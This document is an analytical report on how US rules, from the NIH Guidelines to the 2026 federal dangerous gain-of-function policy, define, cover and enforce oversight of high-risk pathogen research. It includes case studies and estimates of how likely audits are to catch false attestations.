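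The closest thing to a measure is the phrase "non-trivial likelihood" in the definition of "has the potential". Experts need not be highly confident that an outcome will happen, but outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely" do not count. If "could potentially result" means the same thing, this definition sets a lower boundary for potential DGOF research. It does not help a scientist find the upper boundary, because the policy doesn't define "substantial risk".

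The word "seeks" makes intention count, so a team that tried to make H5N1 spread between mammals would be doing DGOF research even if it had little chance of success. Research also qualifies based on what it "achieves", which nobody can know until the results are in. A vaccine study may begin as ordinary research and become DGOF research when an unexpected mutant appears, and the scientist must then halt it immediately.

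Two other passages make the division harder to apply. Under the first, a scientist whose funded project has not gone to independent review must halt it if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research". Potential DGOF research is already defined by what could happen, so the scientist must judge the possibility of a possibility. The second concerns the risk mitigation plan, which scientists must submit before review. By definition, the plan must not allow DGOF or potential DGOF research, yet the policy elsewhere permits agencies to fund potential DGOF research after review. Most likely, reviewers are meant to approve projects only once scientists have changed them enough to remove the danger, but agencies' guidance will have to settle the point.

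The role of medical benefits in the test is also unclear. The U.S. Government states that some research should not go ahead under any circumstances, but also that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products. In a footnote to the definition of DGOF, it asks readers to weigh potential medical countermeasures against the potential harm, but it doesn't explain how much benefit, if any, could take an experiment out of the prohibited category.

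### When computer research becomes laboratory research

The 2026 federal policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if scientists use software to design a new biological agent. The exception is research that involves an entity of concern, meaning a foreign person or institution that the government considers a security risk. A team at an American university could therefore use federal money to develop a model that designs viruses, as long as the team works only on computers and without such partners.

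The exemption ends when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that would meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research, even if nobody has synthesized the DNA yet. If the team applied for money to build one of its designs, the university would have to assess that design as it would any other proposed organism, before anyone ordered materials.

Drawing the line here is reasonable if the main danger is an escape from a laboratory, because a computer file can't infect anyone. It works less well against deliberate misuse. Under the policy, a significant societal harm could include an information hazard, a risk that comes from knowledge itself, and a working design for a dangerous virus seems to be a clear example. But the team could produce the design without breaching the ban, and another laboratory might later build the virus with private money.

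Earlier rules left the same gap. In an opinion article, a group of authors praised the 2024 policy's rules for laboratory work but argued that the government still needed rules for computational tools such as AI, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The 2026 policy instead assigns the subject to an interagency group that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The draft NIH biosafety policy wouldn't fill the gap, because it covers only research in laboratory settings.

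### The same cases under each rule

The table applies each rule to the same set of cases, assuming that federal money pays for the work. The AI-designed virus is a hypothetical virus that could infect people. The answers for the older policies describe how their wording would have applied. Some answers for new kinds of organism are uncertain because officials have not yet had to rule on them.

| Case | NIH Guidelines | Draft NIH policy | DURC, 2012 and 2014 | Pandemic potential, 2017 and 2024 | 2026 federal policy |
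|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing an unmodified Risk Group 2 pathogen | Not covered | Covered; delegated review possible | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The 2011 H5N1 ferret experiments | Covered, because the teams engineered the virus | Covered; full IBC review | Covered | Covered | Prohibited |
| Mirror organisms | Unclear | Probably covered; NIH approval | Not covered | Doubtful | Prohibited if serious societal harm could result |
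| AI-designed virus, as a computer file | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No binding rule | Not prohibited, unless an entity of concern takes part |
| The same virus, once built | Covered | Covered; NIH approval if it has no assigned containment level | Covered only if it counts as a listed agent | Covered if pandemic spread is likely | Prohibited or reviewed, depending on likelihood |

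Only the draft NIH policy covers growing a Risk Group 2 pathogen such as *Salmonella*, because it is the only policy that addresses the everyday risk of a laboratory worker becoming infected. Growing another dish of *Salmonella* doesn't give anyone a weapon, so it makes sense that the dual-use policies don't cover the experiment.

All of the rules cover the ferret experiments, although the NIH Guidelines do so only because both teams used genetic engineering. The older dual-use policies led to a review, after which an agency could fund the work, but Wain-Hobson reads the 2026 policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's altogether.

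Mirror organisms are the hardest case for the rules' wording. These organisms, which nobody has made, would consist of mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, and some scientists fear that immune systems and natural predators would fail to recognize them. They would not appear on lists of known pathogens, and they would not be enhanced versions of those pathogens. Even the NIH Guidelines fit badly, since their definition of synthetic nucleic acids refers to molecules that pair with natural ones, and mirror-image DNA would not normally do so.

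The U.S. Government addresses the problem in a footnote that places creating mirror organisms under the outcome of enhancing an agent's harmful consequences. Wain-Hobson calls this excellent. Other scientists consider a ban premature, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*. The footnote works only because somebody had already thought of mirror organisms, and it in effect adds a one-item list to a policy that was supposed to do without lists.

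An entirely new virus designed by AI raises the same difficulty, and no footnote resolves it. Most of the seven outcomes describe a change, such as increasing transmissibility or altering a host range, but a virus designed from scratch has no earlier form for comparison. Officials would probably still apply the policy, because it expressly refers to plans to create an agent as well as to modify one. But they would have to decide whether to compare the new virus with its nearest natural relative or with no virus at all.

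The draft NIH policy has a more practical procedure for organisms of mixed origin. The scientist must consider the Risk Group of every source of genetic material, what each sequence does, and whether the sequences might be more dangerous in combination. She must initially assume that each sequence will work as it did in its original host. An AI-designed sequence with no natural source may have no Risk Group to consider, but the project would then go to NIH as work with a novel agent.

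The AI-designed viruses that RAND discussed would probably be allowed under the 2026 policy. They infect bacteria, which are living organisms, so they could count as biological agents, and some might infect a new range of bacterial hosts. But it's hard to see how a virus that kills laboratory bacteria would overwhelm hospitals or close an export market, and without possible harm on that scale, the research is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF.

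### The suspended projects

The suspensions of 2025 are the best evidence of how officials apply broad wording. Executive Order 14292, as quoted by the University of Maine, defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that made an infectious agent or toxin "with the potential to cause disease" more pathogenic or more transmissible. In June 2025, NIH announced that it would terminate such projects in certain foreign countries and suspend funding for the rest.

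Forty NIH projects were still suspended when the 2026 policy appeared, and about half involved tuberculosis, according to the *Science* article that Huxiu republished. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, had earlier counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. The group also cited a letter in which NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

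Surprisingly, a rule about catastrophic outbreaks can cover research on tuberculosis, which kills many people but spreads slowly and is usually curable with antibiotics. Researchers routinely study how the bacterium becomes resistant to those drugs, and conferring resistance is one of the seven outcomes. Tier III-A of the NIH Guidelines exempts resistance that a microbe is known to acquire naturally. The 2026 federal policy does not, so tuberculosis researchers will depend on reviewers finding that their work could not seriously harm society.

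The number of projects NIH suspended depended on how it applied the order as well as on the order's wording. The director's office had asked the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the NIH institute that funds much of this work, to identify projects that might fall under the order. Its staff did so, but then cut the list to the projects they judged to meet the definition. In a statement reposted as OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called that assessment inappropriate and said Memoli had ordered the staff to submit every project for a temporary pause. The 40 suspended projects therefore seem to include some that specialists had judged to be outside the definition, so the figure is a count of precautionary suspensions rather than of dangerous experiments that NIH found.

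Some of the suspensions look odd even as precautions. Huxiu's translation describes suspended projects that studied the immune system's antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly. A study of antibodies alone is hard to describe as research that makes an infectious agent more harmful. It might count if it also identified mutations that let a virus escape those antibodies, but the article does not report that these projects did.

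### Predictable lists or adaptable outcomes

Scientists who want tighter rules have also criticized the 2026 wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has called for stricter controls since the bird flu experiments, said the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026, an extract from Sara Reardon's *Science* article). Two agencies could apply the same words to similar projects and reach opposite results, which would be a problem for a university that has to certify its applications to both.

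Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. Her criticism carries some weight because she doesn't oppose oversight in general. She told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that she was "cautiously optimistic" about the 2024 policy, which seemed to her designed to avoid a chilling effect on necessary work. Her objection in 2026 is partly that researchers can't always predict the outcome of an experiment. They do experiments, she told *Science*, because they don't know what will happen.

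The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) also objects to the breadth of the categories. It supports strong oversight of pathogen research but warns that shutting down all the work they cover would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) argues that existing safeguards already support safe science and asks what specific gap the new review committee would fill.

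Supporters can answer that question by pointing to gaps in the earlier rules. The list of 15 did not include coronaviruses, the 2017 framework did not cover pathogens with low fatality, and neither was written with mirror organisms in mind. Wain-Hobson argues that no number of lists can cover everything the life sciences may produce, so he welcomes case-by-case review of the grey areas. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a focus on the potential consequences of the research.

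The supporters are right that a fixed list will miss some dangerous experiments, but officials can combine a list with a rule for whatever is missing from it. The draft NIH policy does this, so most scientists get a quick answer and only those with an unfamiliar agent have to wait. The 2026 federal policy could work similarly if agencies published examples of projects that clearly fall inside or outside each category. A tuberculosis researcher could then check, before spending months on an application, whether a standard resistance study needed review.

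The chilling effect is harder to establish. The suspensions show that broad wording can stop research that many specialists consider safe, but they happened under the 2025 order, before the independent review body existed. If that body quickly clears most borderline projects, the main harm will be delay. Researchers may still avoid whole subjects because they fear a five-year funding ban, but this would be difficult to measure because funding agencies have no record of experiments that nobody proposes.

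## Which institutions the rules reach and which they miss

A rule that describes the bird flu experiments exactly may still not apply to a laboratory that repeats them with its own money. That depends on whether the institution receives federal money and, if it does, how much of its other work the funding conditions cover.

### Project-only and institution-wide rules

A funding condition may apply only to the work a grant pays for (a project-only rule) or to all relevant work at a funded institution (an institution-wide rule).

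Suppose, as a hypothetical, American laboratories are running 100 equally risky projects. Federal money pays for 60 of them, private money pays for 20 at universities that also hold federal grants, and companies without federal money run the other 20. A rule that applies only to federally funded projects would cover 60. Extending it to all projects at institutions that receive federal money would raise the total to 80, but would still miss the 20 run by companies without that money.

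Federal agencies have used both kinds, and the two most recent dual-use policies combine them.

| Instrument | Money that brings an institution or project under it | Type of rule | Privately funded work at a funded institution | Institutions without that money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | NIH support for recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research | Institution-wide | Covered if it uses these molecules | May comply voluntarily |
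| 2012 DURC policy | Federal money for the project | Project-only | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2014 DURC policy | Federal money for life sciences research | Probably institution-wide | Probably covered if it used a listed agent | Strongly encouraged to comply |
| 2017 P3CO framework | A proposal for federal money | Project-only | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2024 policy | Federal money for life sciences research | Mixed | Institution to oversee it, where the agency had authority to require this | Strongly encouraged to comply |
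| 2026 federal policy | Federal money for life sciences research | Mixed | Institution must identify and report it; no ban | Strongly encouraged to comply, with a warning about eligibility |
| Draft NIH biosafety policy | Any NIH funding | Institution-wide | Covered | Encouraged to comply |

The 2012 policy told agencies to review research that they funded or conducted themselves, so it did not cover privately funded projects. The 2017 framework had the same limit. According to NIH, the title of the health department's version called it a framework for "guiding funding decisions", so officials had no decision to make about scientists who did not ask for money.

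The 2014 policy seems to have required a federally funded university to review its work with the 15 listed agents even if a private donor paid for it. The official notice, published by GovInfo, gave review duties to institutions that received federal money for life sciences research, and exempted only those that received none. However, *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes all the dual-use policies from 2012 to 2024 as applying only to federally funded research.

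All 15 agents were also subject to the Select Agent Regulations, so a company without federal money had to register any anthrax it held, even though it did not have to review its anthrax research for dual-use risks. The 2026 policy also covers agents that are on no list. A company without federal money does not have to register those agents or review its research on them for dual-use risks.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) would have dealt with privately funded work more directly. Agencies with the legal authority were to make funded institutions attest that they oversaw such work under the same framework as their federal projects. A university would have had to find the risky projects, weigh their risks and benefits before they went ahead, carry out a plan to reduce the risks, and report the number of such studies every year. NIH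 abandoned its plans for applying the policy on the day they were due to take effect, according to an agency statement reposted by the University of Connecticut.

### How wording moves the boundary

The draft NIH policy would bind institutions with "any NIH funding", not just those with NIH support for recombinant research. An engineering college whose only NIH grant pays for medical imaging software would therefore have to apply the rules to a laboratory where a private donor funds work on disease-causing bacteria.

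The draft would apply whatever the size of the grant and would cover awards already running on its effective date, so the college could not delay compliance until its imaging grant expired. It could, however, give up the grant. A company with one small NIH award and a large private pathogen programme might do the same, since the condition would now apply to the whole programme. By requiring more of each funded institution, NIH may end up funding somewhat fewer of them.

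The 2026 federal policy instead applies to institutions that receive federal funds for life sciences research. An agricultural college supported only by the Department of Agriculture would come under that policy but under neither set of NIH rules. The U.S. Government also counts money for research buildings as life sciences funding, including money to build or renovate high-containment laboratories. A company that accepted federal money to renovate such a laboratory would therefore have to follow the policy, even if it paid for all its experiments itself.

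The policy is inconsistent about which institutions need a review committee. One passage requires a committee only at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with the potential to be DGOF research. Another requires a committee at every institution that receives any federal life sciences funding. A small college with a federal grant to study honeybee behaviour would have to find at least five suitable life scientists for a committee under the second passage, but not under the first.

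The policy binds institutions that receive federal life sciences money and encourages those that "do not receive federal funding" to follow it. Some institutions fit neither description, such as a firm that has a federal robotics contract and runs a privately funded virology laboratory. Officials presumably meant to encourage these institutions too, but the policy's wording leaves them out.

Coverage also depends on an institution's legal boundary. If a professor at an NIH-funded university starts a company to develop her influenza research, work in her university laboratory stays under the university's conditions, even if the company pays for it. If the company moves the work to its own building and takes no federal money, those conditions no longer apply unless the university sponsors the work. The 2026 policy defines a research institution as any legal entity that conducts life sciences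 research and does not mention parent companies or subsidiaries. A large company might therefore keep its federal grants in one subsidiary and its riskiest private work in another, unless agencies prevent this through their award terms.

### Duties for all research, a ban for some

The 2026 policy's ban and independent review apply only to federally funded work, but a university that receives federal funding must check all its life sciences research against the policy's definitions. It must report a privately funded dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) project but may let the work continue.

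The university would take a serious risk by concealing the project, because the policy's funding penalties also apply to tracking and reporting violations. The policy sets no penalty for a privately funded DGOF experiment that the university reports properly. An agency that learned of one might well press the university to stop, but it would have to rely on persuasion or on authority from outside the policy.

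For privately funded work, the 2026 policy is weaker in one respect than the 2024 policy it replaced. In 2024 the U.S. Government wanted institutions to assess the risks of such projects before they began and then reduce them, whereas now it only encourages institutions to make similar plans. But the 2024 reporting requirement applied only where an agency had the authority to impose it, and it covered only the number of studies. The 2026 policy has no such exception, and the government now asks institutions to report the research itself.

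The ban leaves out privately funded projects, even at institutions that accept federal money. The U.S. Government concedes that it would need a new statute to reach companies without federal money, but that doesn't explain why it left out these projects. NIH already attaches institution-wide biosafety conditions to its grants, and a ban on certain experiments would also be a condition on conduct. Officials may have doubted that Congress had authorized a condition this broad. They may also have wanted to avoid a dispute with universities and foundations over research the government doesn't pay for.

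If NIH adopts its draft, a privately funded influenza project at an NIH-funded university would come under both policies. The university's biosafety committee would have to approve the containment and could add security measures where appropriate, and the laboratory would have to report accidents. But no federal body would have to decide whether anyone should make the strain, which is the main question for dual-use oversight.

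The policies of 2014, 2024 and 2026 all "strongly encouraged" institutions with no federal money to adopt similar oversight. The 2026 warning about future eligibility is new, and it covers federal contracts as well as grants, which could matter to a company that hopes to sell vaccines to the government. But an unfunded company files no attestations, so an agency would probably learn about its oversight only if the company later applied for money. NIH does not seem to have settled on a better method, since it used the notice that accompanied its draft to ask the public for strategies to encourage compliance at institutions it doesn't fund.

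### Subawards and research abroad

A university often passes part of a federal grant to another institution as a subaward, and under ordinary grant rules it has to pass on the relevant conditions too. The 2026 policy also requires the lead scientist to name key collaborators and their institutions, tell the agency if they change, and make sure collaborating partners have proper training.

It is less certain whether a subaward would bring the second institution fully under the draft NIH policy, because the draft doesn't define "receives any NIH funding". Suppose a hospital enrols patients in an NIH trial led by a university and receives a small share of the grant. If that meets the condition, all the hospital's laboratory research with biohazards would have to comply. In 2024, the U.S. Government addressed a narrower case, in which one federal agency simply passes money to researchers on behalf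 of another. The agency that first provided the money remained responsible, and the final recipient counted as the research institution. The 2026 policy has no equivalent passage.

Funding conditions usually cover less of an institution's work when the research is done abroad. In the United States, a university with an NIH grant for recombinant research must follow the NIH Guidelines for all its recombinant research. In other countries the Guidelines apply mainly to research that NIH supports, so a British university with one such grant would have to follow them for that project. The project must also comply with the host country's rules. If the country has no such rules, NIH requires a biosafety committee that it recognizes, or an equivalent body, to approve the project and the national government to accept it in writing.

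In one respect the 2026 policy is stricter abroad than at home. It bans federal money for any life sciences research, even a survey of butterflies, in a country of concern, meaning one that the government regards as a security risk. It also bans federal money for research anywhere outside the United States by a person or institution on the government's list. For projects in other countries, the agency must judge whether the institution meets American standards of oversight. These rules don't apply to private money spent abroad, although the U.S. Government "encourages global cessation of DGOF research regardless of funding source".

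### Three cases at the boundary

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University reported that they had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant into an early strain of the virus that causes Covid-19. They tested the viruses in mice bred to be highly susceptible. The combined virus killed 80 percent of the mice it infected, compared with all of those infected with the early strain and none of those infected with Omicron.

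A dispute soon arose over who had paid for the experiments. The scientists had acknowledged NIH grants in their paper, and an official at the NIH institute concerned said they had not told it about the planned work. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and the NIH grants had supported only tools and platforms that the team also used.

If the university was right, the 2017 framework did not apply, because nobody had asked a federal agency to fund the experiments. When a rule covers only federally funded projects, whether it applies depends on who paid for the experiment, and laboratories do not keep their accounts by experiment. A technician on a federal grant may prepare cells that a colleague uses in a privately funded study, and both may use a freezer that a third funder bought. The 2026 policy does not define "federally funded", so the same dispute could arise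 again. If federal money paid for any part of an experiment like this, and reviewers judged it potential DGOF research, it would need independent review before it began. If the university paid for everything, the university would only have to report the work.

The dispute over who paid for the experiments made no difference under the NIH Guidelines. The university received NIH money for recombinant research, so the experiments needed approval from its biosafety committee regardless of who funded them. An institution-wide rule like this applies without anyone having to trace which funds paid for an experiment.

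The second case is the synthesis of horsepox virus. In January 2018, virologists at the University of Alberta in Canada published a paper describing how they assembled the virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Tonix, an American drug company that wanted to develop a smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. Horsepox is not considered a serious threat to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, and critics feared the paper would help someone recreate smallpox by the same method.

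American funding rules had almost no bearing on this project. It took place abroad without NIH support, so the NIH Guidelines did not apply. The DURC policies listed the smallpox viruses but not horsepox. The 2026 policy includes recreating an extinct agent among its seven outcomes, and many scientists believed horsepox no longer existed in nature. An agency might therefore have to refuse such a project today if it judged that serious societal harm could follow, but it could do nothing about a project that needed no federal money.

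Even if the sponsoring company receives a grant, the 2026 policy might not cover research it sponsors elsewhere. The policy requires an institution to evaluate life sciences research "at" the institution, so a company that pays a foreign university to do the work could argue that the research happens elsewhere. The draft NIH policy covers research "conducted at or sponsored by" a funded institution, which would make that argument much harder. The question mattered less in Canada because Canadian law regulates work with human pathogens regardless of who pays.

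A city code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, found an unlicensed laboratory after noticing a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. A company that dealt in medical test kits operated the laboratory. The case became public in 2023, when officials described about 1,000 mice and containers labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens.

The company was not operating on a federal research grant, so no funding condition bound it. It had no biosafety committee answerable to NIH, and a business that avoids licensing is unlikely to follow a policy for grant recipients just because the policy encourages it to. The labels don't establish what anyone did with the materials, and there is no good evidence that the company was trying to make a pathogen more dangerous. Reedley is therefore a better example of a gap in biosafety rules than of a gap in dual-use policy.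 Any laboratory that stores infectious material carelessly can endanger its neighbours, even if it does no dual-use research.

### How much research the rules miss

There appears to be no official count of privately funded research on high-risk pathogens in the United States, and spending figures give only a rough idea of how much might fall outside the rules. NIH's budget is somewhat less than $50 billion a year, and the American drug industry spends perhaps twice as much on research and development. If all of that private money paid for unregulated pathogen experiments, more spending would fall outside NIH's rules than within them.

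Most of the industry's money, however, pays for clinical trials, drug chemistry and other work that no dual-use policy would cover. Some also goes to companies and universities that are already subject to conditions because they receive federal awards. Private spending is large enough that the rules could leave a serious gap, but the totals don't measure how much of the research is dangerous.

The number of biosafety committees registered with NIH is no better a measure, and neither is the share that belong to companies. A company may have a committee because it receives NIH money for recombinant research, because it is testing in people a gene therapy it helped develop with NIH funds, or because it chooses to follow the NIH Guidelines. A count of company committees therefore leaves out the companies of most interest, those that follow no federal rules. The count also doesn't measure the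 amount of research, since one committee may oversee a single trial and another several hundred projects.

The 2024 policy would have produced some evidence, because funded institutions were to report how many privately funded studies they oversaw. The 2026 policy should eventually produce more, because each funding agency's annual report to the White House will include what universities tell the agency about private projects.

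The public may not see the reports, because agencies will treat them as proprietary business information where appropriate. The independent review body is required to publish only its recommendations on projects that seek federal funding. The reported figures will depend on how institutions apply some vague definitions, so a university that reports no private DGOF projects may have none, or it may have set a high threshold for what counts.

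Even complete reports would cover only funded institutions. In the example of 100 projects, they would include the 20 private projects at universities but not the 20 at unfunded companies. The university count is not a sound basis for estimating the company count, because companies and universities pursue different research for different reasons.

Companies have also been largely absent from the discussions in which officials might have learned about their work. According to the notice published by GovInfo, 16 research institutions responded when the government asked for comments on its proposed 2014 policy: 11 universities, three teaching hospitals, a non-profit organization that owned two of those hospitals, and a public health laboratory. None was a company, though professional associations may have represented some companies. Companies had little reason to comment on a policy that would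 not bind them.

### Whether risky work moves to private settings

Critics of funding conditions often warn that strict rules will drive dangerous research into places with weaker oversight. This displacement happens only if scientists or funders move work because of the rules. It is a separate problem from the gap in the rules' coverage, because a company may work without federal money for ordinary commercial reasons, and its research would be outside the rules anyway.

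The most direct evidence comes from opinions voiced at a two-day workshop in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024. Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 people, including biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists, to discuss the 2024 policy. Participants worried that the policy would push riskier research overseas or into less regulated settings, and one complained that "only organizations who get funding have to implement it".

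These people came from universities, medical research institutes and federal laboratories, and the organizers had invited them through professional networks and biosafety associations. They know how laboratories respond to new rules, so their concern deserves some weight. But they were predicting what the policy would do before it took effect. They could explain with authority why a scientist might want to leave a funded institution, but they were less likely to know whether private laboratories were taking on the work.

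One workshop participant predicted instead that lead scientists would become "wordsmiths" who learned to describe their projects in ways that avoided review. That would be much easier for a scientist than finding a new employer. If it is common, strict rules may lead to misleading proposals more often than they push research elsewhere, and an agency that saw fewer declared high-risk projects could easily mistake one effect for the other.

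How easily scientists can move work beyond a funding rule's reach depends on whether the rule covers only federally funded projects or all research at institutions that receive federal money. If it covers only funded projects, a scientist can replace her federal grant with private money and stay in the same laboratory. If it covers the whole institution, she has to move the project to one without federal funding, which may mean giving up her university post, her colleagues and access to a high-containment laboratory. Few private funders would want to pay for a new high-containment laboratory just to make influenza more transmissible, since the result would be hard to sell. Work that needs less equipment, or that might lead to a profitable vaccine, could move more easily.

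None of the three cases shows that funding rules displaced risky biological work to places they don't cover. The Boston scientists stayed at a university with extensive federal funding. The horsepox team worked in Canada because its members were already there, and its sponsor wanted a vaccine. The Reedley company doesn't seem to have moved a research project out of a regulated institution. The cases show only that risky work can take place outside particular funding rules.

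The 2025 suspension offers a better test. NIH stopped at least 40 projects for reasons that had little to do with how well each laboratory was performing. A researcher could follow those laboratories for several years to see whether they published similar work with private support, whether their scientists moved to companies or other countries, or whether the work ended. Comparable laboratories whose projects continued would show how much movement was normal. No such study is known, and it would miss companies that kept their results secret.

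There is little evidence of displacement so far, but cases could go unrecorded because the institutions most likely to receive displaced work don't have to report it. The risk is probably greatest under the project-only parts of the 2026 policy. A university scientist whose proposal an agency rejects as DGOF research may look for a private funder and continue the work in the same building. If the university follows the rules, the government will at least learn of the project from the next annual report.

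## How compliance is monitored and enforced

Under the 2026 federal policy, government officials learn about risky research mainly from the people who want to do it. A scientist classifies her own experiment, her university vouches for the classification, and federal reviewers work from the documents the university sends them. NIH's biosafety rules also rely on institutions to supervise themselves, but they add accident reports and published minutes, which outsiders can check.

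### One proposal, from attestation to annual review

Suppose the virologist with the influenza project applies for a federal grant. Before submitting, she must decide whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to her answer in writing. The U.S. Government expects her to weigh informational and "epistemic" risks as well as biological ones, though it doesn't explain what an epistemic risk is. If she attests that the work falls in neither category, the application goes ahead like any other. If she thinks it may fall in either, she must first complete an initial risk-benefit analysis with her university's institutional review entity.

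The university must exclude anyone with a conflict of interest from this committee of life science experts. The policy also encourages the university to include local residents and members of its biosafety committee.

Next, an official called the institutional contact for DGOF research certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. The university also attests that the proposal was evaluated and that the scientist classified it correctly. The policy sets no scientific qualifications for the contact, who could be a research administrator with no training in virology. Such a person would probably rely on the review committee, but the policy requires the committee to analyze a proposal only when the scientist has already said that her work may qualify as DGOF research. A university could therefore certify a scientist's mistaken claim that her work doesn't qualify without another virologist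 reading the proposal.

The funding agency checks the attestations for proposals it is considering funding and looks for dangerous work that the scientist and the university missed. It must then send both positive and negative attestations to the review body and the White House budget office. Read literally, the requirement to send attestations "on all potential DGOF research" would exclude negative attestations that the agency had accepted. Agencies will presumably send those too, because an auditor needs them most.

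If the agency wants to fund the influenza project and considers it potential DGOF research, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. Both go to the single independent review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. In a declared emergency, or when the research is critical to national security, agency heads can ask for a review within 30 days.

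The review body is independent of the applicant but not of the government. Funding agencies set it up, and its members include federal officials and specialists in fields including microbiology, law enforcement and ethics. Members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The body makes a recommendation, and the policy doesn't expressly forbid an agency to fund a project against that advice. But if the body had found that the project was DGOF research, the agency would have trouble defending its decision, because the policy bans federal funding for such research.

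Once the grant begins, the virologist must follow the approved plan. At least once a year, the university's committee must check that she is following it and that the safeguards still suit the work. The agency must approve any changes to the plan. If the risk increases, she should stop and tell the committee, the contact and the agency. If the work may have become DGOF research, she must stop immediately and notify all three within 24 hours.

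The 24-hour rule will be hardest to follow when a result is ambiguous. Suppose a virologist finds that a ferret in a neighbouring cage has developed a fever. The virus may have spread through the air, or a technician may have carried it on a glove, and finding out which could take a week of sequencing. Because the duty begins when the research "may" meet the definition, she should report before she knows. She would then have to wait for permission to resume, and the policy sets no timetable for that decision. If she guesses wrongly and carries on, she risks losing her funding and being ineligible for up to five years, since the penalties cover failure to recognize DGOF research as well as failure to report it.

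Federal inspectors visit laboratories registered under the Select Agent Program, but the 2026 policy does not provide for inspections of its own.

### The autumn deadlines and 16 January

The review body was due by 18 October 2026, and the guidance to institutions and the government's list of foreign entities of concern were due by 17 November. Both deadlines have passed. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a July report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, gave mid-November as the expected implementation date.

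As of early December 2026, no public announcement of the review body, NIH's guidance or the list is known. Officials may still have met some of the three deadlines, because they have to publish the list only "as appropriate", and the policy requires the review body to provide its members' names but doesn't say to whom. The lack of any known guidance is stronger evidence of a missed deadline, because universities need to receive the guidance to follow it.

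The policy also sets two deadlines for guidance. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue it to institutions, and another gives each department 180 days to issue guidance specific to its own mission. An agency that published everything in January could claim to have met the later deadline. The White House must clear all the plans before they are released, which may delay them further. The policy itself took more than a year, although Executive Order 14292 allowed 120 days for it.

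The policy sets no penalty for an agency that is late. Any delay mostly hurts scientists, because the 2025 suspension continues in the meantime.

By 16 January 2027, the policy requires every institution with federal life sciences funding to appoint its contact and review committee, start annual training, and write procedures for identifying DGOF and potential DGOF research among all its life sciences work. Agencies must include the new compliance terms in their awards by the same day. A university whose procedures are not ready can't send an agency any proposal classed as potential DGOF research, so universities that do such work have a strong reason to meet the deadline. Even if guidance had arrived on 17 November, universities would have had only 60 days to act on it. COGR complained that the 2024 policy placed substantial new burdens on researchers and administrators, even though that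 policy gave institutions a year to prepare.

### What random audits would catch

The review body may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. If every audit of a false attestation exposed it, a scientist who filed one a year for three years would have about a 58 percent chance of being caught at the 25 percent audit rate (1 − 0.75³). At a 5 percent audit rate, that chance would fall to about 14 percent.

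Both figures are correct only if auditors recognize every false attestation they examine. If auditors examine a share *q* of negative attestations and recognize a share *d* of the false ones they examine, the chance that they catch her at least once in three years is 1 − (1 − *qd*)³.

| Share audited each year | Every audit detects a false attestation | Half do | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
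| 25% | 58% | 33% | 7% |
| 5% | 14% | 7% | 1.5% |

How often auditors detect false attestations matters as much as how many attestations they audit. Auditing 25 percent of attestations and detecting a tenth of the false ones among them catches as many as auditing 5 percent and detecting half. The policy doesn't describe what an audit involves. An auditor who rereads the application will see only what the scientist chose to include, while one who asks for laboratory notebooks might find pilot data she left out.

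The policy says the body "may" audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations, so it does not require any audits. The workload suggests that the actual rate will be well below that ceiling. If agencies received 20,000 negative attestations a year (an illustrative assumption), auditing 25 percent would mean checking 5,000 files, or about 20 every working day. Auditing 5 percent would still mean four a day. The same people would also be trying to finish reviews of potential DGOF proposals within 90 days.

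Random selection directs most of that effort to work that raises little concern. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 attestations are false, and all 20 come from the 1,000 proposals that involve dangerous pathogens. Auditing 1,000 files at random would include one false attestation on average, while auditing the 1,000 pathogen proposals would include all 20. A small random sample is still useful because it could show whether false attestations also occur where officials don't expect them. But a body with few auditors would do better to assign most of them to the pathogen proposals, if the policy's reference to random audits allows this.

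The agency's own check could matter more than the audit because it applies to every proposal the agency considers funding. If agency staff recognized one false attestation in three, and perfect auditors examined 5 percent of the rest, the scientist's chance of being caught within three years would rise from 14 to about 75 percent. This estimate is too high because it assumes the two checks are independent. If the application omits the decisive evidence, agency staff and auditors will probably both miss the false attestation.

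The audits may do more to correct misunderstandings than to expose fraud, because a scientist who has misread the definition will usually describe her experiment openly, which makes her mistake easier to find than a lie. The audits would also give officials an estimate of how often scientists misapply the definition, which nobody has now.

### Biosafety committees, accident reports and assurances

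NIH's own system depends on the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which has at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection with the institution. For the influenza project, the IBC would assess the containment, facilities and staff training, and the virologist could not begin until it approved. The committee must keep checking approved work. Under the NIH draft, its approval would last at most three years, after which she would have to submit a new application.

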